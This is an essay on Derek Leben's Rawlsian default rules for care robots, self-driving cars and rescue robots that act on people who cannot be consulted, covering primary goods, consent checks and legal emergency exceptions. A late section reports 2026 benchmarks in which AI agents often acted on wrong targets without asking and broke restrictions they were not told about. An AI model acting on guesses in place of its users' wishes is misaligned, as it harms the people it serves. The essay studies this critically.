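# Default priority rules for autonomous systems when the people affected cannot be consulted

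## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Machine ethics is the study of what rules should govern machines whose actions can help or harm people. It includes the study of autonomous systems, which choose between actions without a human deciding each case. Such a system sometimes has to act on a person without being able to find out what she wants, so it needs a default, a rule to follow until it learns her wishes. The philosopher Derek Leben has worked out the fullest proposal for one, first in the article *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) and then in the book *Ethics for Robots* (2019), which extends the idea to medicine, rescue and policing.

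Three cases show the problem.

A care robot lives with an elderly woman and finds her unconscious on the floor. It can start an emergency treatment that will probably save her life but may injure her, or it can call an ambulance and wait. It has no record of what she would want. Japan set aside 2.3 billion yen in its 2013 budget for robots that look after the elderly, though none that Leben knew of at the time carried life-saving equipment.

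A self-driving car loses its grip on a wet road. It can still steer a little, but whichever path it takes, it will hit one of two pedestrians in half a second. Human drivers already have roughly similar accidents. In October 2008, a car in Clearwater, Florida, slid on standing water into a bus shelter and killed a 72-year-old man who was waiting out the rain.

A rescue robot in a flooded building may be able to reach only one of two groups of people before the water rises. Leben notes that after a nuclear accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, robots may be the only rescuers that can go in without risking more human lives.

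In each case the machine has to choose, and doing nothing also harms someone. The best-known rule for robots, the first law from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, therefore doesn't help. It forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Leben points out that the law breaks down when every available option, including doing nothing, leads to harm for someone. The machine also cannot ask the people affected, because the woman cannot answer, the pedestrians have no time to, and the people in the building are out of reach.

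The cases differ in whether consultation would solve the problem. If the woman woke up and said what she wanted, the care robot would know what to do. The car would still have to choose between the pedestrians even if both could speak, because each would presumably ask it to spare her. A default therefore has to stand in for a person's own judgment about her life in the first case and settle a conflict of interests in the second, and Leben uses one procedure for both.

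The procedure starts from the presumption that each person wants primary goods before anything else. These are goods needed for almost any plan of life, which Leben lists as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. The system estimates how each available action would affect each person's share of these goods, then chooses the action that makes the largest loss to any one person as small as possible. If a person has made her wishes known, her own ranking replaces the presumption. The care robot therefore treats the unconscious woman, because she is presumed to want to live, unless she refused such treatment while she was able to decide. The car steers towards the pedestrian with the better chance of surviving the impact. The rescue robot's choice depends on how many people are in each group and how much each of them stands to lose.

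### From crash algorithm to general default

Engineers often reply that a well-built car never gets into such a position. Leben responds that American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000 a year. That figure covers fatal crashes of every kind, and Leben grants that true dilemmas are rare among them. His better answer is that any system that steers away from collisions has to rank them, and a system that treats all obstacles as equally bad has already assumed that hitting a person is no worse than hitting a bin. He made the same point in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, saying that every choice in programming a machine reveals some moral assumption. Designers therefore cannot avoid having a ranking, though this argument does not settle which one they should have.

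One way to get a default rule is to train a machine on human moral judgments. Leben objects that the machine would also learn human prejudices, so he looks for a moral theory instead. The candidates he takes most seriously are utilitarianism, which favors the action with the best total of benefits and harms; libertarianism, which forbids violating a person's rights without her consent; and contractarianism, on which the right rule is the one that self-interested people would agree to under fair conditions. He chooses contractarianism because he thinks that morality evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate and that contractarianism does this most reliably. Readers can take the default seriously without accepting this large claim about the origin of morality, and Leben invites those who are not persuaded to think of the rest of his book as "cooperation for robots".

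The 2017 article, *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, was narrower than the book. It dealt with cars that must harm either pedestrians or passengers, and it compared each person's probability of survival. A summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), gives an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the path of a car carrying one passenger. If the car brakes and goes straight on, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls to 0.01. The algorithm compares only the worst chance of survival under each action and picks the action where that chance is higher, so it sends the car into the four pedestrians. If the two figures were swapped, it would send the car into the wall, which a utilitarian algorithm would do in both cases.

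Many readers will find the first of those verdicts hard to accept, and Leben discusses this worry in the article. The example is useful here because it is so simple. Everyone in it wants to survive, nobody's religion or plans are considered, and survival is the only good at stake. The book keeps the concern for the worst-placed person but adds health, opportunity and essential resources to the goods, allows a person's stated wishes to change the values, and changes how the rule handles ties. The proposal becomes a default in the full sense only with these changes, because it is then an assumption about a person that a machine starts with and can later drop.

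### Rawls's original position

The "Rawlsian" in the article's title refers to John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, described the principles of justice as those that free and rational people, concerned to further their own interests, would accept in an initial position of equality. He called this the original position. A veil of ignorance makes the position equal. The people choosing do not know their class, wealth, race, sex, talents, values or religious convictions, or the state of their society. They keep general knowledge, such as how markets work and how people tend to behave. They cannot tilt the rules in their own favour because they do not know which rules would favour them.

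Critics including Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel have said that people behind the veil cannot choose rationally, because they do not know what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains Rawls's reply that people can choose the background conditions for pursuing their final purposes without knowing what those purposes are. He therefore lists primary social goods, which people will need whatever their purposes turn out to be. These are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

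A robot that has just found a stranger on the floor does not know her aims, just as Rawls's parties do not know their own. The same solution is therefore attractive, which is to act on what she needs whatever her aims are. Rawls later compared the parties to trustees or guardians who do the best they can for the people they represent, which is even closer to the robot's position.

Still, Leben changes Rawls's theory considerably. Rawls leaves health off his list of social goods, while Leben treats health and life as two of the main goods. Rawls also wrote about the basic structure of society, including its constitution, economic system and families, whereas Leben explicitly applies the theory to individual decisions. A rule that suits the design of a tax system does not necessarily suit a single swerve. A citizen lives under a tax system for decades and can gain in one year what she lost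 in another, but a pedestrian hit by a car has no later collisions that could make up for the harm.

The agreement behind the veil of ignorance is also hypothetical, and Ronald Dworkin objected that only actual agreements can bind people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Rawls's behalf that the original position is meant to help people find out what their own convictions about justice commit them to, not to create obligations. That answer fits Rawls's use of the idea better than Leben's, because a citizen can read the argument and check whether she shares its premises, while the robot acts on the conclusion even though the unconscious woman cannot check them.

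### Consent

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for longer, but its normal rule is that a doctor asks the patient first. Leben takes two principles from medical ethics: beneficence, which requires acting for the patient's well-being, and respect for personal autonomy, a person's authority to decide about her own body and life. When the two conflict, he sides with personal autonomy, so a medical robot must not treat a patient who genuinely refuses, even when she will die without treatment.

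Emergencies are the recognised exception to the requirement for consent, because there may be no time to explain the options and the patient is often unconscious. Leben writes that most bioethicists accept that a doctor may then treat without consent, and he extends the same permission to his care robot. The exception also covers nearly all crashes involving his cars, since there is almost never time to consult anyone beforehand.

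The consent update requires the machine to ask people what they want when there is time, and to replace its assumptions with their answers. Leben illustrates the need for it with a robot shop assistant that refuses to sell a packet of cigarettes because the sale would lower the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004 percent. The default ranks primary goods, such as health, above secondary goods, such as cigarettes, which some people want and others do not. That ranking is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but the customer is entitled to reverse it for herself, and it is absurd for the robot to insist on it once she has asked twice.

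Leben's glossary describes a libertarian view on which consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise violate a right. His own theory gives consent the unusual role of updating a person's preferences. It supplies information about what she values, and the procedure then runs on the corrected values. The two views usually recommend the same action, but they differ over the unconscious woman. In Leben's theory, a good guess about her preferences is a weaker version of consent, but on the libertarian view even an accurate guess is not consent, so the robot needs some other justification for touching her.

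### The ethics engine

Leben calls the whole procedure an ethics engine and models it on a chess program. A chess program represents the board, maps the possible moves and the positions they lead to, gives each position a number, and applies a rule to pick a move. The numbers can be crude. Claude Shannon's program of 1950 counted a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The Leben version has people where the chess program has pieces:

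1. Represent the people. The machine records who is involved and what each person now has of the primary goods. It may use physical facts that affect those goods, such as age and size, which change the odds of surviving a crash, but not religion, nationality or occupation.
2. Map the actions. For every action open to it, the machine predicts how much of the primary goods each person would end up with.
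3. Value the outcomes. It subtracts what each person has now from what she would have afterwards.
4. Update by consent. If there is time, it checks the resulting ranking with the people concerned and corrects it. Leben numbers this step 3.5, because a machine often has to skip it.
5. Apply a rule. The rule is leximin, which picks the action whose worst result is least bad and breaks ties by comparing the next-worst results.

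His example has two people, Ethan with 12 units of primary goods and Sean with 34. The first action would leave them with 3 and 4 units (changes of −9 and −30), the second with 33 and 48 (+21 and +14), and the third with 28 and 59 (+16 and +25). The engine selects the third because its worst change is +16, compared with +14 for the second and −30 for the first. The book misprints the 16 as 14, but this does not affect the result.

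Because of the subtraction, the engine compares how much people gain or lose rather than where they end up. If it had compared final positions, it would have selected the second action, because Ethan's 33 units there are better than his 28 under the third. "Worst-off" in this engine therefore means the person who loses most or gains least, who may not be the person who has least. Rawls's own principle for economic inequalities favours the least advantaged members of society, so the two can give different results. In a rescue, that difference could determine which group the robot goes to first.

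The engine has a deliberately old-fashioned design based on fixed rules. Leben compares it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by applying such rules to a very large number of positions. He contrasts it with AlphaGo, Google's Go program, which learned from recorded games and made moves that its own engineers could not explain. He accepts that fixed rules may make a machine less powerful, but they let people trace why it acted as it did.

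### Three separate questions

Disputes about this proposal often run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

One question is which default is best. Leben's rule is one option, and others include saving the most lives or always protecting the passenger. The argument is about what people generally need and how to weigh one person's loss against another's. Most of Leben's book is about this question.

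Another question is whether any default can respect the person it is applied to. Suppose the unconscious woman belongs to a faith that forbids blood transfusions, and the robot, not knowing this, gives her one. Even if the default was the best bet available, she may still complain that somebody else's list of goods determined what happened to her body. A better list would not answer that complaint. Leben relies here on the consent update, which helps only people who can be asked or have already stated their wishes.

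The remaining question is who has the right to choose a default that binds others. This is a question of legitimacy, which is separate from whether the choice is correct. Leben, a moral realist, thinks moral problems have objectively better and worse solutions, and he likens finding them to building a bridge. But an engineer who has calculated the load correctly still needs permission to build. Brändle and Schmidt (2021) argue in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* that proposed solutions to the moral problems of self-driving cars all run into reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable citizens of a liberal democracy hold moral and religious doctrines that cannot all be true. These problems include the everyday distribution of risk on the road as well as the rare dilemma. The question of legitimacy is also harder for the car than for the care robot, because a woman who takes a care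 robot into her home could at least have a say in its settings beforehand, whereas a pedestrian has usually had no dealings with the company that programmed the car.

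## When a person counts as unable to be consulted

A default applies only to people whom the machine cannot consult, so someone has to define who they are. If the definition is too loose, the machine will override people who could have answered. If it is too strict, the machine will wait for answers that never come. A reasonable definition is that a person counts as unable to be consulted when the machine cannot get from her, before it has to act, an answer that amounts to her own decision. This can happen in five ways:

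- **No time.** The car on the wet road has half a second.
- **No consciousness.** The woman on the floor cannot hear the care robot's question.
- **No capacity to decide.** A patient is awake and talking but too confused to understand what the robot is asking.
- **No way to reach the person.** People in the flooded building may be perfectly clear-headed, but the rescue robot has no line to them.
- **Too many people to ask.** A machine that controls a floodgate affects everyone downstream, and the water would arrive before it had polled them.

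Several of the conditions that prevent consultation often occur together. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, which guides research on human subjects, describes emergency patients who may be unconscious, awake but in shock, or without time to consider the risks. A legal representative is often unavailable too.

Distinguishing the causes still helps because they have different remedies. Ten more minutes would allow consultation if time were the only obstacle, but not if the patient had advanced dementia. An unconscious woman's daughter can speak for her, but ten thousand strangers have no such representative. Lack of capacity is the only one of the five causes that requires a machine to set aside something a person has said, and it produces most of the hard cases.

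### Leben's consent procedure

The consent update depends on the machine being able to recognise a genuine wish. Leben gives it a procedure for this:

1. **Time.** The machine checks whether it has time to confirm what the person prefers. If not, it follows the default.
2. **Agreement.** It looks for verbal, written or implied agreement.
3. **Freedom from pressure.** It checks whether somebody else is forcing her to agree.
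4. **General impairment.** It checks for conditions that weaken any decision, such as being a child, being drunk or having a cognitive impairment.
5. **Relevant knowledge.** It checks that she knows enough about the matter in hand. A cancer patient should understand what her cancer will do at its present stage and what the main treatments offer. It doesn't matter whether she understands trains.

The machine applies these checks more strictly when the person could lose more. Leben takes this idea from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1989 that a more important decision requires a higher threshold of competence. A robot selling cigarettes might ask one true-or-false question about lung disease. A robot tattooist whose client wants a spider across his whole face would test him for intoxication, make him wait, and have him take an online course on how often people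 get tattoos removed. Someone refusing life-sustaining treatment would face the strictest checks.

The sliding standard makes sense as a guard against serious mistakes, but it means that the same patient might, at the same time, be competent to accept an operation and not competent to refuse it, because refusing could harm her more. If the machine measures possible harm by the default's own list of goods, it will count a patient who refuses blood on religious grounds as risking her life by refusing and losing nothing by accepting. The people whom the default fits worst will then face the hardest checks.

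Leben's procedure also has a gap, because the robot looks for pressure from other people but never from itself or the company that sells it. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) lists criteria for valid consent that overlap with Leben's, including free will, mental fitness, true beliefs and legal age, but adds that the party asking for consent must not mislead the person or hold her in its power. A woman who relies on a care robot for her meals may find it hard to refuse what it suggests.

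### The emergency exception in law

The legal emergency exception to consent rests on a presumption much like Leben's. The Tennessee judge Drowota (1978), in *State, Department of Human Services v. Northern*, wrote that courts must first assume that a patient wants lifesaving treatment, unless something she said while competent contradicts this. He cited a 1965 Illinois case about a woman who was disoriented when she reached hospital but had repeatedly said that she opposed transfusions on religious grounds. The Illinois court held that it was right not to order a transfusion.

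The United States rule for emergency research, 21 CFR 50.24, is much more detailed. Research needs tighter limits than treatment because researchers are testing something unproven, partly for the sake of future patients. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows an ethics board to approve a study without consent only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study could directly benefit the patients. Consent must also be unfeasible for all three of these reasons: the patients' condition prevents them from giving it, the treatment has to start before anyone could get consent from their legal representatives, and the researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. The Food and Drug Administration introduced the rule as a narrow exception in *Protection of Human Subjects;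 Informed Consent* (1996).

The designer of a robot that gives an established treatment is in a position more like a researcher's than an emergency doctor's, even though the robot is not doing research. The designer and the researcher both write a plan months ahead for people they have never met, while the doctor decides about the patient in front of her.

The research rule also imposes duties that Leben's procedure lacks. Researchers must commit to trying to reach a legal representative while there is still time for the treatment to work. If they cannot find one, they must try, where feasible, to ask whether a family member objects. Afterwards, someone must tell the patient as early as possible what happened and that she may leave the study without penalty. A care robot could do most of this. It could ring the woman's daughter while preparing the treatment, then explain what it did when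 the woman wakes and stop if she tells it to. The car could only explain its actions afterwards.

### Whether only unresponsiveness should count

Later in his book, Leben proposes a much simpler test of capacity. He argues that doctors, psychiatrists and judges already struggle to tell when a patient is incompetent, so a medical robot should treat a patient as incapable only if she is unconscious or otherwise unable to respond. The robot must respect any explicit request she makes. This is inconsistent with his own procedure, in which the robot also checks for drunkenness, immaturity and cognitive impairment. The two passages conflict over whether the robot must respect an explicit request from a drunk patient.

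Leben applies the simpler standard to a real case. In January 1978, Mary Northern, who was 72, lay in a Nashville hospital with gangrene in both feet after frostbite and burns. Her doctors wanted to amputate, she refused, and the state of Tennessee asked a court for authority to consent for her. Her court-appointed guardian described her as coherent, intelligent and of sound mind. A psychiatrist, John Griffin, also found her generally lucid, but reported that she thought her feet were black from soot or dirt and was sure they would heal. He said he would have believed she could decide for herself if she had appreciated the danger and still refused.

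In *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), two judges of the Tennessee Court of Appeals visited a patient in intensive care. The judgment put her chance of survival at 5 to 10 percent without amputation and about 50 percent with it. The judges found her articulate and intelligent, and incompetent only to decide whether to have the amputation. They allowed a state official to consent for her, but only once both her doctors had certified that she needed the operation immediately to save her life. A week later, in *Northern v. State of Tennessee, Department of Human Services* (1978), the Tennessee Supreme Court left that order in place and wrote that the entire case depended on whether she could understand the surgery and make a reasoned decision about it.

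Drowota, who agreed with the appeal court's decision, explained that the patient's refusal did not make her incompetent. If she had recognised how her feet looked and smelled, and that her doctors were telling her she needed surgery to live, the court would have respected her choice, however unwise it seemed.

Leben's care robot would instead have told Northern the diagnosis and recommended amputation, and if she had answered that she wanted no ambulance and no doctors, it would have done nothing. Leben calls this the safe strategy and therefore the maximin one, but in his own engine, leximin run on the default values would choose amputation. Those values depend partly on the chance of survival, which was 50 percent with amputation and 5 to 10 percent without it. Refusing would not have preserved the use of her feet either, since Drowota noted that they were dead whether or not the surgeons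 removed them.

A better argument for Leben's standard is that a machine may mistake disagreement for incapacity, and then repeat the mistake in every home where it works. Judging Northern's capacity took a psychiatrist, testimony from her doctors and a bedside visit by two judges, and Drowota still thought the case was close to the limit of what the state may do to a person. No designer should be confident that a care robot could make that judgment alone.

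That argument is weaker for a man delirious with fever who shouts at a hospital robot to take out the drip he agreed to that morning. He is responding, so by Leben's standard the robot takes it out. But recognizing that he does not know where he is takes no fine judgment, and what he said that morning is better evidence of what he wants. In a 1973 Pennsylvania case that Drowota discusses, a woman had refused surgery while competent and later refused it again for delusional reasons, and the court likewise relied on her earlier refusal.

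A four-year-old who refuses stitches can also respond. Leben's standard gives a plainly bad result in this case, but the robot still has no reason to apply the default rule right away, because it can usually ask a parent.

These cases suggest that the standard should depend on what the robot is about to do. The appeal judges in Northern's case held that a court may act before a hearing to keep a situation from getting worse, but may not authorise something irreversible, such as an amputation, without notice and a hearing. Under a similar rule, a care robot would never operate on someone who was still able to say no, which keeps Leben's protection where a mistake does the most damage. It could call a doctor over the objections of a patient who seemed badly confused, so that a human would judge her capacity. That is still an interference, and a patient who clearly understands her situation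 should be able to forbid it.

### When to ask and when to act

Even when a machine can consult someone, the delay may cost her more than the answer is worth. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the default is wrong for this person, L is what she loses if it is wrong, and C is the cost of waiting for her answer, in the same units as L. Suppose a care robot thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a patient would refuse the treatment it is about to give, and that she would lose 60 units if it treated her against her wishes. The expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × 60 = 6. If waiting costs 3, the robot should ask. If she is bleeding and waiting costs 20, it should act.

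This is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version for language models that compares the expected gain from a question with the effort it requires from the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules.

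The simple rule assumes that a question always produces a usable answer. If the patient is drowsy and has only an even chance of giving one, asking is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, which no longer exceeds the 3 units lost by waiting. The rule also ignores the option of acting first and accepting correction later, which *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in its calculation. If a correction could undo two thirds of the harm, only 20 of the 60 units would be at stake, and asking would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, too little to justify waiting. A robot can rely on later correction when it turns up the heating, but not when it is about to amputate, because an amputation can't be reversed.

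A larger problem is where the numbers come from. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested an adaptation of Dong's method that scored each question by how much it would reduce the model's uncertainty. Among the questions the method approved, these scores had no correlation with a separate judge's ratings of the questions' value. A machine can apparently measure its uncertainty without identifying which uncertainties matter. The size of L is also a problem, because a robot that counts only primary goods will assign almost no loss to an unwanted transfusion that saves a life. And if consent is a permission as well as a source of information, the robot may have to ask the patient even when it is nearly certain of her answer.

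### Whether AI agents ask

None of this helps if the machine doesn't detect that there is something to ask. Researchers repeatedly tested for this failure in 2026 in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. The tasks included software maintenance and research reports, so the results are only indirect evidence about robots in emergencies.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from fully explicit to very vague. Depending on the model and the software around it, the agents asked a question in between 1.7 and 44.5 percent of runs. When they acted, they acted on a wrong target 9.6 percent of the time if the instruction named the target exactly and 75.1 percent of the time if the instruction was vaguest. A sharp rise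 in L, as used in the rule above, barely changed how often they acted, from 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained to 64.0 percent when it would spread to shared systems and be irreversible. However, the researchers signalled the higher stakes only through the wording of the instruction.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, with 20,160 trials across five models and four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of trials in three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth. When an instruction left out a restriction, agents finished the task 77.5 percent of the time, about as often as with full instructions, and broke the restriction every time they finished. This result is partly built into the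 test, because nobody told the agents about the restriction or replied when they asked. But a care robot that has not been told about a patient's faith is in the same position, and can complete the treatment perfectly without detecting that anything is wrong.

Agents that notice missing details often fill them in themselves. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions put to three research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers in which the agents showed no sign of noticing. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps.

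If a system states its assumption, the user can at least object to it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated.

Training can make agents much better at asking when they need to. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and across both vague and clear instructions it judged correctly whether a question was needed about 84 percent of the time. In Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model trained to ask for help at the right moments also completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to kinds of work it had not trained on. The low rates in the other experiments therefore seem to result more from how developers build agents than from a fixed limit of the technology.

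### Inability that designers create

Sometimes a system's design is the only reason a person cannot be consulted. Ji and colleagues found that the same model asked questions in 31.8 percent of runs inside its maker's own harness and in 10.5 percent inside another. They suspect that the first harness gave the model a ready-made tool for asking the user questions. Leaving out such a tool makes people harder to consult, even when they are at the keyboard.

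Self-driving cars raise the same issue over a longer period. Leben's point that a car almost never has time to consult anyone before a collision is true of the last half second. But the manufacturer could have asked the owner when she bought the car, perhaps years earlier, how much risk she would accept to spare someone outside it. It could not have asked the pedestrian, because nobody knew who would step into the road.

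Under the emergency research rule in the eCFR, researchers cannot skip consent if they had a reasonable way to identify the likely patients in advance. By that test, only the pedestrian counts as unable to be consulted. The owner could have been asked, however much weight an answer given years earlier should carry. The woman with the care robot could also have been asked about any emergency that her doctor could have foreseen. The time available for asking should therefore start on the day the designer could foresee the choice, not when the sensors detect it. If the manufacturer never asked the owner, the car will still need a default when it skids, but the manufacturer cannot justify applying it to her by saying that there was no time to ask.

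## Why health and opportunity stand in for unknown wishes

When a machine must rely on a default, Leben proposes that it protect primary goods. He took the idea from Rawls, whose list had a different purpose and different items.

### Two lists of primary goods

The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, quotes Rawls's definition of primary goods from *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "things that every rational man is presumed to want". Rawls gave the full list in his essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, which appeared in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*:

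- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association and the political liberties
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth

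A society's institutions can guarantee or share out everything on this list, but they can't do that with health, so Rawls classed it as a natural good, like intelligence, which institutions influence but do not directly control. In the essay he also set aside special medical needs and assumed that every citizen's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range. He hoped to extend the theory to harder cases later, and accepted that if it could not handle even ordinary health needs, he might have to abandon the idea of primary goods.

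The philosopher Norman Daniels extended Rawls's theory to health care without adding to its list of primary goods. In *Just Health Care* (1985), he argued that disease and disability keep people from functioning normally, which shrinks the range of life plans open to them. Rawls already required fair equality of opportunity, so on Daniels's account a just society has to provide the care that protects this range.

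Leben simply adds life and health to the list. He leaves out offices and their powers, and he counts only enough wealth to cover the essentials, since he thinks any more has no moral relevance. The two approaches differ over a patient who will die within days whatever anyone does. Treatment cannot make many of her plans possible again, so Daniels's argument gives only a weak reason to treat her, whereas on Leben's list each extra day of life is a good in itself.

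Leben counts something as a primary good if people need it to acquire anything else. Nobody can write a hit musical while starving or enslaved, for example. Cleanliness, sexual abstinence and religious obedience are secondary, because people can live dirty, promiscuous and godless lives and still obtain televisions and coffee. He uses the same test to define harm. Killing takes away life, battery takes away health, deception takes away opportunities and theft takes away essential resources. John Locke's natural rights of 1689 were similar (life, liberty, health, limb and goods), and Leben doubts that this is a coincidence.

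The word "secondary" is misleading here. Leben's test picks out things that are useful as means, so anything people want purely for its own sake fails it. A woman may want her health mainly so that she can look after her daughter, who is not a means to acquiring anything. A good can therefore be "secondary", in the sense that not everybody needs it, and still matter just as much to the person who has it.

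Opportunity is the vaguest item on the list, and Leben makes it more definite by splitting it into a person's own capacities and the conditions around her:

| Her capacities | Her surroundings |
|---|---|
| Perception | Access to accurate information |
| Basic movement | Unrestricted mobility |
| The ability to prefer one thing to another | Essential material resources |
| A minimal understanding of the world | Minimal environmental protection |

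He argues that no principle separates the two columns, although many libertarians accept rights only to the things in the left column. If it is wrong to paralyse someone, it is also wrong to lock her in a room. If it is wrong to blow harmful smoke in her face, it is also wrong to fill the air she breathes with it.

This is persuasive for movement and perception. It is harder to see why the ability to have preferences should pair with food and shelter. Essential resources also appear twice, as part of opportunity and as a separate good, so a designer who followed the list literally would count the loss of someone's food twice. In his next chapter, Leben adds respect for a person as an individual, which he says qualifies just as much as the other goods. That brings him closer to Rawls's social bases of self-respect, but a designer who copied the four-item list would leave out respect.

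### The argument from unknown aims

The case for using these goods as a default has four steps:

1. People need certain goods for almost any aim.
2. A person whose aims are unknown therefore probably wants those goods.
3. When a machine cannot find out what a person wants, it should do what she probably wants.
4. The machine should therefore protect those goods first.

The opening claim is very plausible for life and basic health, though there are exceptions, such as a hunger striker. It is less clear about how much of each good people need. A juggler needs working hands and enough to eat, but beyond some point more health won't make him a better juggler. The claim therefore implies that a machine should protect a sufficient amount of each good, but Leben's engine counts every unit, including those a person could lose without changing any of her plans.

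Acting on the most probable wish can also go wrong when one mistake does much more harm than another. Suppose a treatment slightly improves a patient's chance of recovery but damages her voice. Out of 100 patients, 95 would be glad of it and gain 1 unit each, while 5 care most about singing and would lose 30 units each. A robot that follows the most probable wish gives the treatment to everyone, and the patients as a group end up 55 units worse off (95 − 150). It should instead compare the expected losses from giving and withholding the treatment, across all the aims a patient might have. This correction keeps the idea that when people's aims are unknown, the robot should favor goods that are useful for many aims.

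The serious gap is in the word "first" in the conclusion. Even if everyone wants health, it does not follow that everyone ranks it above other things, as Leben's own examples show. About three billion people took commercial flights in 2013 and 210 died, roughly one in 14 million. Those passengers gave up a little safety for travel, which he counts as a secondary good. Smokers give up some of their long-term health for cigarettes. American football players play despite knowing their sport raises their risk of Alzheimer's disease. Leben says he would not make the football player's choice, but that the original position requires him to respect it.

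Flying is the most damaging of these examples for a strict ranking, because the passengers are so ordinary. Let T be what a trip is worth to someone and L what her life is worth to her, in the same units. Setting other costs aside, flying makes sense for her if

T > L / 14,000,000

She could value her life ten million times as much as the trip and still be right to go. She ranks life far above travel but doesn't put it first at every level of risk, and hardly anyone does. If one flight in a hundred crashed and killed everyone aboard, she would have to value the trip at more than a hundredth of her life to be right to go. Leben says he probably wouldn't fly at those odds but wouldn't morally criticize someone who did. That person would have unusual values, but a default that always put life first would also be wrong about the ordinary passenger.

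Leben is inconsistent on this point. In his fourth chapter he writes that everyone values primary goods equally, because losing them handicaps everyone equally. In his fifth he writes that people do not all value these goods equally or rank them above secondary goods such as smoking and plane travel. The later statement is right, because the same loss can handicap people unequally. Blindness, for example, damages a painter's plans more than a singer's. The consent update would also change little if everyone had the same ranking. But Leben has the machine start by weighting all primary goods equally and placing them above all secondary ones, so he needs some reason to think that this is a good first guess.

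Putting health and opportunity first is a good guess at a person's wishes when the threatened loss is large and preventing it burdens the person little. The unconscious woman could lose nearly everything she hoped to do, and few people would rather die than put up with the discomfort, expense or injury of treatment. The robot shop assistant was in the opposite position, since it refused to sell cigarettes to prevent a tiny loss. Even without a correction from the customer, its ranking was a bad guess about what a person in a shop would want.

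### Whether the list favours some ways of life

By 1973, Rawls's critics were asking whether any such list could be neutral. In *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz argued that a society designed on the assumption that people prefer more wealth to less would be unacceptable to someone who turned out to be a socialist. Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are more useful for individual life plans than for a way of life that depends on a particular kind of community. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2002), János Kis argued that the whole method faces a dilemma because the veil requires the primary goods to be neutral but cannot make them so.

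One reply in *A Theory of Justice* is that a larger share does no harm, because nobody has to accept more than she wants. That is a fair answer about money, which an ascetic can give away. It fails when a robot delivers the good directly into someone's body, as with the unconscious woman, who cannot decline her treatment.

In his essay in Sen and Williams, Rawls instead based the list of primary goods on a conception of citizens as free and equal people with two overriding interests. These are interests in being able to act on a sense of justice and in being able to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. Citizens need the primary goods to do these things, whatever they happen to desire. Rawls denied that surveying people's aims could settle what the primary goods are, and he admitted that people may have few aims in common.

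Leben cannot simply borrow this reply, because his default is supposed to be a guess about what people want. If the list depended on an ideal of citizenship, the robot would be treating the unconscious woman because a free and equal citizen needs her health, and it would have no obvious reason to stop if it learned that she didn't share the ideal. He has to defend the list as a prediction, so he should try to reduce bias in it as a source of error.

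Assuming that people value life and health probably causes little error. Schwartz's socialist would still want treatment for a bleeding wound, and Leben leaves out surplus wealth, the good Schwartz objected to. The assumption is less reliable for opportunity. A nun in an enclosed order has chosen to give up unrestricted mobility, so a rescue robot that assumed she valued it as much as her neighbours did would overestimate her loss when a flood closed the road.

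Rawls, in Sen and Williams, valued free movement and choice of occupation partly because people need them to act on a change of mind. This part of his argument applies even more strongly to survival. If the woman recovers, she can refuse further treatment or change her plans, whereas no one can correct a mistaken decision to let her die. When her wishes are uncertain, there is therefore some reason for a machine to favour keeping her alive. That reason is weaker if the treatment would leave her permanently unable to make decisions, or if she would regard it as a lasting wrong, as some religious patients would.

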